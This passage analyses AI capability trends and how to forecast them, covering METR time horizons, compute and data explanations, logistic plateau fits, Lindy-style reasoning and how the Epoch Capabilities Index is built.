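This gave 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude in compute. The researchers fitted a single slope to all the data but let each combination of family and benchmark have its own starting level. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (a "shared-slope R²" of 0.906).

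The levelling-off among the largest models may come partly from how Meta trained Llama. Meta used the same text for every model size, so the largest had the least text per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could reach the same loss under the Chinchilla equation, which raised the R² to 0.949.

A bending curve fits even better, with an R² of 0.972, and implies that each further increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less. Under that curve, slower compute growth delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. Thirty points from two families can't show whether the bend would continue in larger models. The same data imply that algorithms improve about 3.5x a year, but with a 95% interval from 1.9x to 37x.

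Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that other models also predict a constant ε, so the test cannot distinguish their model from those. The forecast of a long delay also depends on the research equation, which the test does not check.

### When AI does the research

The research equation has no term for researchers, human or artificial, so it rules out a self-sustaining loop in which AI systems improve algorithms, better algorithms produce better AI researchers, and progress accelerates without more compute.

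In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour, L, with a weight α:

growth of A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L]

The estimate of α used for OpenAI, whose staff grew 1.6x a year, is 0.67. The table applies the equation to several growth rates. Its last row shows a hypothetical case in which AI assistance makes the effective supply of research labour grow 4x a year.

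| Compute growth | Research labour growth | Horizon growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | not an input | 3.4x a year | 206 days |
| 2x a year | not an input | 1.8x a year | 413 days |
| 4x a year | 1.6x a year | 2.6x a year | 263 days |
| 2x a year | 1.6x a year | 1.7x a year | 461 days |
| 2x a year | 4x a year | 2.3x a year | 311 days |

Human hiring at the old rate barely softens a compute slowdown, but rapid growth in AI labour could offset most of it.

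The best evidence on AI labour is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3x to 3x). METR thought AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

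This finding conflicts with the assumption that only compute drives research, but outsiders can't check it properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't settle what AI itself contributed.

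Joel Becker, who wrote the compute paper with Whitfill and Snodin, now expects models to reach remarkable milestones before slower compute growth can have much effect, as he writes in *Straight lines on graphs*, a blog post from May 2026. The recent pace supports this view if it continues. A 16-hour horizon in May 2026 that doubled every four months would reach one month in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, and a working year of 2,000 hours around September 2028. With the older seven-month doubling time, it would reach those lengths in 2028 and 2030, so slower compute growth would have more time to affect progress.

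### A failure rate for each step

Another explanation is that horizons grow because models get more practice data. It builds on a model of Toby Ord's, in which a task is a series of steps and the agent has the same chance p of failing at each one. The chance of completing n steps is

P = (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of completing a task of n steps equals one half when n is about 0.69/p, where p is the chance of failing at each step. An agent that fails at 2% of steps has a 50% horizon of 34 steps, and halving its failure rate doubles the horizon. Under this model, METR's original trend means that the failure rate halved every seven months.

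Growth in training data could account for the steady fall in p. Suppose p falls as a power of the amount of relevant training data, D, so that p ∝ D^(−s). The horizon then grows as D^s, so exponential growth in data produces exponential growth in the horizon. Training sets grew about 2.4x a year while the horizon grew 3.4x, which gives s = 1.4. If growth in relevant data slowed to 1.5x a year, horizon growth would fall to about 1.8x a year.

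Under this model, progress should continue longest in mathematics and programming, as it should if text runs short. Software skills should not transfer very far to fields with little practice data.

METR's repeated trials suggest that an agent's failure rate depends more on which steps it doesn't know how to do than on how often it slips at random. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. If failures were random slips, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would succeed on all six of METR's attempts for only one task in 64.

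A single failure rate is too simple, however. It implies that the 80% horizon is 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas METR found a factor of four to six. It also implies that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 23% of internal research tasks that would take people two to four hours, and 13% of those that would take four to eight hours. With a single failure rate, they would have completed only about 5% of the longer tasks.

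Tasks of the same length probably differ in difficulty, so agents still complete the easier long ones. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code for running models. A model with a separate failure rate for each kind of work would fit the data better, but it would be harder to refute because it has more adjustable rates.

The Llama test is also evidence that the amount of data isn't the only cause. Every Llama 3.1 model learned from the same text, yet the larger ones had longer horizons. This could still fit the data explanation if larger models learn more from each page. The fit improved when Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for text per parameter, which suggests that both compute and data matter.

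### Forecasting from the date alone

A forecaster could ignore the inputs and extend the line. Becker says most people distrust this method at first, then accept it after seeing straight lines predict better than their own guesses.

Events in 2025 gave some support to this view. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that bigger training runs and much more reinforcement learning would produce very fast progress that year, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical trend but did not jump sharply, so a forecast based on the growth in inputs could easily have been too high.

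But a forecaster still has to choose which trend line to extend. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, the 207-day doubling time, which was fitted to the longer record, gives a horizon of about seven hours in May 2026. A four-month doubling time gives almost 17 hours. Mythos Preview's result of at least 16 hours was much closer to the second forecast, though METR had changed its task suite in the meantime.

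Either trend line will hold only while the causes behind it keep producing the same combined growth. They may do so for the next few doublings, but are unlikely to in the 2030s if compute growth slows by then.

### Other domains and real work

If one broad cause such as compute drives the trend, time horizons in different fields should grow at similar rates even if their levels differ. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and operating a computer, though the data for many of them were less robust. On its tracker, METR summarises the result as similar exponential trends at different levels. Becker found it striking that the slopes were so similar, since agents were much worse at using a computer by sight than at programming.

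Similar slopes are some evidence that compute or general pre-training drives the trend, rather than practice data that developers build for particular fields. But the way people estimate task lengths can also change a slope. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from public software projects, compared with every 143 days on METR's own suite for models from 2024. The SWE-bench times are estimates for engineers who already know the code, and they may understate how long the easier problems would take an outsider. That would widen the range of task lengths and make progress look faster.

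METR also scored its tasks for "messiness", using 16 features of real work such as limited resources and changing conditions. Agents did worse on messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the suite. The November 2026 update tested judgement more directly. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. These results show lower ability, but only repeated tests could show whether that ability is also improving more slowly.

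Companies' own research tasks are a harder test for AI agents. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give horizons 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of this gap comes from whose times are used to measure task length. When METR applied its method to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times predicted.

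Naam also reports slower growth, which a difference in who does the timing would not explain. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Between March and October 2026, they rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these four figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two ranges, gives the following horizons.

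| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew about as fast as METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely grew. The 80% figures are uncertain because they extrapolate the curve far below two hours, though the October value agrees with Naam's. The two horizons had grown at the same rate on METR's suite. If their growth rates differ in real work, agents are getting better at occasionally completing long tasks much faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones. A forecast of when agents can take over a job would then depend heavily on how reliable they need to be in that job.

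### Cost per task

Horizons could also grow because developers spend more on each attempt. Reasoning models such as o1 do better with more compute per question. METR limits the tokens and time agents can use, and checks that the limits are high enough. Its chart therefore shows roughly what a model can do with ample compute, regardless of cost. If each generation needs more compute per task, the trend is a conditional regularity that depends on rising compute budgets.

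Spending on agents is rising. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October 2026, or $300 for each hour of an eight-hour day, up 62% in a month. At the 90th percentile, the daily figure was $23,000, up 105%. Growth of 62% a month would multiply spending more than 300-fold in a year, so it can't continue for long. But these figures are totals, and researchers may be running more agents on more tasks without spending more on each task.

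Rising cost per task does not have to end the trend, because longer tasks are worth more. If a person costs $100 an hour, a 16-hour task costs $1,600. An agent that succeeds half the time would need two attempts on average, so each attempt could cost up to $800 if checking the result were free and every retry had the same chance of success. For a 160-hour task, the limit would be $8,000 per attempt. An agent's cost can therefore grow in proportion to its horizon without making it less competitive. An economic ceiling would appear only if cost grew faster than the horizon until it exceeded the cost of human work. The ceiling would be lower than this calculation suggests if agents fail every time on many tasks, as GPT-5 did, because retrying those tasks would not help.

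Running old and new models on the same tasks with the same spending limit would show how much of the trend comes from larger budgets. If the horizon still doubled every four to seven months, the trend would be due to better models. A much longer doubling time would mean that a large part of the improvement had come from spending more on each run.

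## The 2026 forecast that progress was about to level off

A forecaster can also look for a ceiling by fitting an S-shaped curve to the time-horizon data and seeing where it flattens, without estimating compute, text or money. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted such a curve to the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and concluded that growth had passed its steepest point on 6 June 2025. Within months, METR measured horizons several times longer than their curve allowed.

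### The maximum implied by the curve

Ge and colleagues' first model is a logistic curve:

h = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here h is the horizon, t the release date, M the maximum, r the early growth rate and t₀ the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper. At t₀ the exponent is zero, so h = M/2, and the maximum is twice the horizon at that point.

That value can be estimated from models released just before and after June 2025. METR's estimate of the time horizon for o3, released in April, is about 90 minutes according to *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, but 110 minutes in METR's own paper. GPT-5, released in August, had a horizon of 137 minutes. A straight line between the two models gives 111 to 122 minutes on 6 June, which implies a maximum of about four hours.

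METR had already published a longer horizon than that for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes the result, which METR added to its tracker on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, has a horizon of roughly 12 hours, and in May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

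Part of the increase came from a new set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the maximum by the same percentage gives about six hours, which is still only half of Opus 4.6's horizon.

### Errors measured in minutes

Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits a line to the horizon's logarithm. Squaring errors in minutes gives the newest models almost all the influence on the fit. METR's original value for GPT-2 was 2.4 seconds, according to the website *AI Doubling Rate*. If a curve overestimates that tenfold, the squared error is about 0.13. If it misses GPT-5's horizon by 10%, the squared error is 188, more than 1,000 times larger.

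The curve can therefore be badly wrong about older models while adding almost nothing to the fitting error. A logistic with a maximum of 3.7 hours that passes through o1's 39 minutes puts GPT-4 at 14 seconds, when METR measured 5.4 minutes. The difference is only about five minutes, but the curve's figure is too low by a factor of more than 20, so it greatly overstates how much AI improved between GPT-4 and o1.

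Measuring errors in the logarithm of time seems better for judging whether growth is exponential, because exponential growth means a constant ratio over equal periods. The reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian also supports using the logarithm, since it found that difficulty for AI rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, except on tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. Someone who cares about hours of work might still prefer to measure errors in minutes, because an error of an hour matters more in practice than an error of a second.

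The same method would have failed two years earlier. By mid-May 2024, six of the 15 models were out, the latest being GPT-4o, with a horizon of about 9 minutes. A logistic curve with a maximum of 9.2 minutes and an inflection in early 2023 fits all six horizons to within ten seconds. Five weeks later, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 18 minutes.

Ge and colleagues also judged their 2026 forecast on the data they used to make it. They report a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic and 340 for METR's exponential, but acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors. The logistic also has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential.

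Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from April 2026, used a better test. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures, including the logarithm of METR's horizon, showed strong evidence that progress had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models.

### Why an inflection is hard to see coming

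Even with a better choice of error, data from before a curve's inflection point contain little information about its maximum. The table shows three invented horizons that start at one minute and initially double every year. One keeps doubling, and the other two follow logistic curves with different maxima.

| Year | Exponential (minutes) | Logistic, maximum 1,024 | Logistic, maximum 10,240 |
|---|---|---|---|
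| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 126 |
| 8 | 256 | 205 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 931 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 819 | 2,926 |

The lower logistic reaches its inflection at year 10. At year 8 it is only 20% below the exponential, a smaller difference than the change in GPT-5's estimate when METR switched task suites. The logistic with ten times the maximum is only 2% below the exponential that year. This is why METR warns that small differences in the data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes" when a logistic is fitted to its left side alone.

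METR's warning also weakens an argument in its own original paper. METR had fitted a logistic curve, found an inflection far in the future and treated this as a reason to doubt an early plateau. Ge and colleagues were right to question this, because if data from the left side of the curve can't locate its maximum, the fitted inflection is weak evidence about when growth will slow.

A slowdown should appear in the doubling time before the curve looks flat. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate has fallen to half its early value by the inflection point, so its doubling time is twice as long. METR's estimates of the doubling time for models released since 2023 instead fell, from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one. Both are shorter than the 207 days estimated for the whole period since 2019.

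### Base ability and reasoning

Ge and colleagues' second model tries to explain why growth might stop. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two abilities:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what the model can do without extended reasoning, and "reasoning" is zero for models not trained to reason. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their contributions. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, progress came from larger models and more text until these became too expensive, and then from reasoning.

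The two inflection dates rest on very little data. Unless one counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended reasoning, the last model on the list without reasoning came out in October 2024, a month before the supposed inflection in base ability. At most seven of the 15 models could reason, and the newest of them came out more than six months before the supposed inflection in reasoning. Both dates are therefore extrapolations of the kind METR warns about.

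Ge and colleagues also tried exponential curves for the two abilities and got an error of 2,875, compared with 204 for the logistic version. But the exponential version reduces to a plain exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, and METR's plain exponential has an error of only 340. The more flexible model scored worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the agents' successes and failures on individual tasks but compared models by their errors in minutes. The gap in scores is therefore weak evidence against exponential growth.

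A 2025 forum post, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, had similarly argued that base models levelled off at task lengths of a few minutes in 2023 and that the trend line mixed two technologies. One commenter replied that two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 18 and 28 minutes without being reasoning models. Another objected that developers use reasoning models to produce training data for better base models, so the two curves need not flatten independently. A third doubted that this would work at the scale of pre-training. In 2026 the author added a note conceding that he seemed to have been wrong.

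The second model is harder to test than the first because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026. METR's older trend gives a horizon of 6 to 7.5 hours on 6 June 2026, depending on whether it starts from GPT-5 or o3. Reasoning reaches its fitted inflection on that date, so it would be at half its maximum. If base ability had nearly stopped improving by then, further progress in reasoning could at most double the horizon, and the plateau would be below 15 hours. Mythos Preview was already above that, although its result lies at the edge of what the suite can measure. METR's original series ended with that model, before the two forecasts were due to separate. METR's November update found some capabilities still growing exponentially. This counts against a plateau, but the update used different tasks.

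### How staggered S-curves can make a straight line

The most useful part of the paper is a theorem about several technologies that each follow an S-curve and whose contributions multiply. If their inflection points are evenly spaced, the product grows exponentially at first, keeps growing as the technologies level off one by one, and flattens only after the last inflection. A forecaster who sees only the product could easily miss that most of the technologies behind it have already leveled off.

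In the version Ge and colleagues prove, growth slows before it stops. All the curves rise equally steeply from the start, and each stops contributing once it flattens. With three widely spaced curves, the product grows about 20x per unit of time, then 7x, then 2.7x, and then stops growing. Its curve would bend visibly on a logarithmic plot.

The line is much straighter if each technology adds almost nothing until it arrives, as reasoning does in their fitted model. Suppose that four inventions each eventually multiply ability by four. Invention number one reaches its inflection in year 2 and the others follow at two-year intervals. If c is the year of an invention's inflection, it multiplies ability in year t by

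1 + 3 / (1 + e^(−2(t − c)))

Multiplying the four factors gives these totals.

| Year | Ability | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.9x |
| 3 | 5.0 | 1.9x |
| 4 | 10.4 | 2.1x |
| 5 | 19.9 | 1.9x |
| 6 | 41.6 | 2.1x |
| 7 | 79.0 | 1.9x |
| 8 | 158 | 2.0x |
| 9 | 233 | 1.5x |
| 10 | 253 | 1.1x |

An observer in year 8 would have seen ability roughly double every year for seven years. By year 10, growth has almost stopped because there was no fifth invention. A fifth invention with its inflection in year 10 would have kept the doubling going.

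This regularity is accidental if nothing makes the inventions arrive on time. It would be less accidental if developers responded to each plateau by spending more on finding the next method. OpenAI's move from larger models to reinforcement learning might be an example. The theorem can't be used to tell these cases apart because it doesn't address where new technologies come from.

### Which claims survive

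Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile. They said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and called continued exponential improvement plausible, so it would be unfair to treat their curve as a confident prediction of a four-hour limit.

But they also claimed that the data did not support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons", a claim that has held up badly. *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, changed the title from a question to the statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, but kept the disclaimer about forecasting in its abstract. The paper's evidence justified asking the question more than it justified the statement.

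Their point about fragility still holds, but the error was in the other direction, and even METR's seven-month trend underestimated the horizons of 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that most reasonable changes to the analysis reduced recent 50% horizons, generally within the already wide margins of error. The choice of tasks mattered more than the analysis. So there was good reason to doubt any precise forecast from these data, but little reason to expect a plateau in 2025.

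### Expecting a trend to last as long again

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to the paper in May 2026. He listed it first among premature predictions of a plateau, ahead of forecasts of solar power and birth rates. In his view, someone who predicts a plateau should either model the process behind the trend, including the growth of data centres and algorithms, or fall back on Lindy's law.

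Ge and colleagues proposed a process, which partly meets his demand, but they estimated its limits from the same horizons they wanted to forecast. They had no separate evidence, such as the cost of scaling reinforcement learning, that reasoning would level off in 2026.

Alexander's figure of a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years follows from assuming that we are equally likely to be at any point in the trend's life. If the trend began in 2019 and is seven years old, it ends within two more years only if its total life is less than nine years, which means that more than 7/9 of its life has already passed. The probability of that is 2/9, or 22%.

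The median remaining life is seven years, because F is equally likely to be above or below one half. The 90% interval runs from about four months to 133 years, so the rule excludes very little. Alexander, who assumes a long-tailed Pareto distribution, also describes seven years as the expected remaining life "on average". If that means the arithmetic mean, the calculation needs a different Pareto distribution, and the chance of the trend ending within two years rises to 40%.

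The starting date matters just as much. Alexander calls 2019 a somewhat arbitrary choice, and his own version of the rule counts from the last time the trend changed. *METR Time Horizons* dates a change to 2024, when horizons began to double about twice as fast.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| Usual start of the scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
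| Faster growth in horizons, 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

The table also shows that a trend can end without a plateau. The older trend ended in 2024 when progress sped up, and the rule gives no separate probability for a slowdown. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, a forum post, raises the same problem of deciding what counts as the surviving thing, along with the question of how often to update the prediction.

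Another objection is that age is informative only for some processes. *The Lindy Effect*, a forum summary of a paper on the subject, explains this with the hazard rate, the chance that something ends in the next moment if it has survived so far. A radioactive atom has a constant hazard rate, so an old atom is no more likely to last than a new one. If we did not know the rate, long survival would be evidence that it was low, and Alexander's rule makes most sense in this situation.

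A process that uses up a finite stock becomes more likely to end the longer it runs. Training runs cannot take a growing share of the world's chips indefinitely, and each year of growth brings that limit closer. It is also doubtful that we are looking at a random moment in the trend's life. People start asking when a trend will end once it is large enough to attract attention, which is more likely to happen late in its life than early.

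## Capability indexes and regularities produced by measurement

The way researchers score AI models can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, a straight line or a plateau, so a trend in measured ability may disappear if they use a different measurement scale.

### Jumps that depend on the metric

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called the abilities behind these jumps "emergent". If such abilities arrived without warning, forecasters could not predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the choice of metric.

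Suppose an answer has n tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability pⁿ. The table shows an invented family of models giving ten-token answers. Loss per token starts at 1.6 and halves with every tenfold increase in model size, and p is e^(−loss).

| Relative size | Accuracy per token (p) | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answer right (p¹⁰) |
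|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 67% | 3.3 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

On a test with 100 questions, the two smallest models would almost certainly score zero. The ability would seem to appear suddenly between the third model and the fifth, even though the number of wrong tokens falls steadily as the models get larger.

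Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric produces sudden jumps in ability, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth curves. With a larger set of questions, even the small models scored above chance. The researchers also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other a correct multiple-choice answer.

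Some jumps in test scores remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plotted test scores against pre-training loss. On several tests of knowledge and mathematics, models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even with a continuous metric. We would expect such jumps under the quantization model of scaling laws.

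An all-or-nothing metric may also be the one that matters to users, because a program with one wrong token may not run. Usefulness can then jump while the underlying accuracy, p, improves smoothly. Forecasters can anticipate the jump by tracking p, even though exact-match scores give them almost nothing to extrapolate from until it is under way.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, which is too soon to show a long trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks together. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho and colleagues assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

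score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b describes how sharply the benchmark separates models. The "link function" σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a logistic curve that converts the gap between capability and difficulty into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score, so the method relies on models with scores on both easier and harder benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks have α = 1 and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50% on the easier benchmark, which gives it a capability of 0. Model B scores 95% on the same benchmark, which gives it a capability of 2.9. B also scores 26% on the harder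 benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is about 4. Model C scores 80% on the harder benchmark, so its capability is about 5.4. We can now compare A with C, although they have no benchmark in common.

These numbers have no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A later version of the index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

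Reducing a model to one number also hides its particular strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian model, which it says gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models (*Our latest work*). A Bayesian model produces a range of plausible fits, each with values for all the capabilities and difficulties, instead of a single best fit. This helps when comparing models with close scores. Under the old method, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, each with a 90% interval about six points wide. The chance that Fable 5 is better can't be calculated from those intervals alone, because an error in a benchmark's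 difficulty could shift both scores in the same direction. With a Bayesian model, a researcher can estimate that chance by counting how often Fable 5 scores higher across the plausible fits.

### Where the spacing comes from

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, though other things people care about need not grow in proportion to the index. But the spacing between scores is determined by the link function, which researchers choose.

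Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50%, 90% and 99% on one benchmark. If we convert scores to capability with a logistic curve, capability rises by 2.2 units in the first year and 2.4 in the second, so progress has sped up slightly. If we use a cumulative normal curve, which has a very similar S shape, capability rises by 1.28 units and then 1.04, so progress has slowed. The choice of curve changes whether progress appears to accelerate, but not the order in which the models rank.

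Using many benchmarks reduces this problem, because a model that scores 99% on one often scores near the middle of the range on another, where the choice of curve matters less. But combining benchmarks also requires assuming that they all follow the same curve, only shifted or stretched. Better uncertainty estimates do not settle whether this is true, because researchers calculate them after assuming the curve's form.

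Benchmarks also depend on the models they measure. Designers try to write tasks that current models sometimes fail, since a test that every model passes or every model fails can't be used to compare them. If AI ability began to level off, designers might write tests that detect finer and finer differences between models. The slope α is meant to correct for this, but if the correction were incomplete, the index could keep rising in a straight line while ability flattened.

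### One picture on two scales

The index has followed roughly straight lines while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. These may be the same trend plotted on two scales. Ho and colleagues matched their capability scores to METR's results and got

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85. Under this equation the horizon doubles whenever C rises by 0.19, or about 4.5 ECI points, which is close to Epoch AI's own rule of thumb of five points. An index that rises in a straight line by 14 points a year therefore corresponds to a horizon that doubles roughly every four months.

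The same step between models can look very different on the two scales. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice as long as Opus 4.5's, so if ability is proportional to the horizon, this step was larger than all progress before it. On the ECI, the step was 5 points, from 150 to 155, compared with 24 points between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

The exponential growth in METR's time horizon might come from measuring tasks by how long they take people, rather than from AI, because a slightly harder task can take a person many times longer. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies human time by a constant factor, steady gains in ability produce exponential growth in the horizon. Hours are still a natural unit for forecasting how much paid work AI could do, but they are a poor guide to whether AI is becoming intelligent at an increasing rate, because intelligence has no agreed unit.

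### Scores near 100%

A benchmark score can level off while ability keeps improving. Under the ECI's equation with α = 1, one more unit of capability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% only to 98%. Ho and colleagues note that errors in a benchmark can stop scores below 100%, which makes the plateau begin even earlier. At the low end, guessing on a test with four options scores about 25%, so early progress from complete ignorance may not show.

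Saturation also makes capability harder to estimate. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simple model of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In this model, a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The uncertainty grows because the logistic curve flattens near the top. Its slope at a score of s is proportional to s × (1 − s), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the same error in the score causes about five times as large an error in estimated capability at 95%.

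The index has no maximum, but it still needs tests that leading models partly fail. If a model answered every question on every benchmark correctly, the equation alone would make its estimated capability infinite, and any finite score would come from other assumptions in the fit. An index based on saturated benchmarks would therefore be very uncertain, and we could learn little from its trend about whether progress had stopped.

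### The speed-up of 2024

Several measures of AI ability began to rise faster in 2024. A smooth change of scale can bend a straight line gradually, but a sharp bend needs either a real change in progress or a change in the scale at that point. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures and found a speed-up in three of them. The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a test of writing machine-learning code.

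| Curve | Equation |
|---|---|
| One straight line | y = a + bt |
| Two lines | one line for reasoning models and one for the others |
| Line with at most one bend | slope may change once |
| Logarithmic speed-up | y = a + t(b + c × ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

A curve with more adjustable parameters usually fits past data better, so the researchers compared the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later models. They then added one more model and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months.

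On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-off advantage and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the study gives stronger evidence that progress sped up than of the exact new rate. The conclusion held across different ways of preparing the data, such as using only major releases or spreading progress evenly between them.

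This kind of test protects against overfitting, but not fully against hindsight. Nobody fitting curves in June 2024 could have included a separate line for reasoning models, because the first ones came out that September.

WeirdML showed no speed-up, and one straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers have not emphasised these conditions in recent reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

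### Reasoning, familiar tasks or chance

Reasoning models are the most obvious explanation for the one-off jump, and the ECI data allow a rough check. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024. DeepSeek-R1, built on the same base model and trained to reason, scored 139.7 a month later. Of two Qwen3 versions from July 2025, the one with extended reasoning scored 144.8 and the one without scored 139.0. Both differences are about six points, close to the gap of nearly five points between Epoch AI's two trend lines in September 2024. Reasoning therefore seems to account for most of the jump, at least on these benchmarks.

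It is less clear that reasoning explains the faster growth that followed. In its later analysis, Epoch AI estimates that leading reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and leading non-reasoning models by 6. But the non-reasoning trend was uneven. The record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the next twelve months. More than half of that 11-point rise came by late September 2024, too soon for reasoning models to have contributed much.

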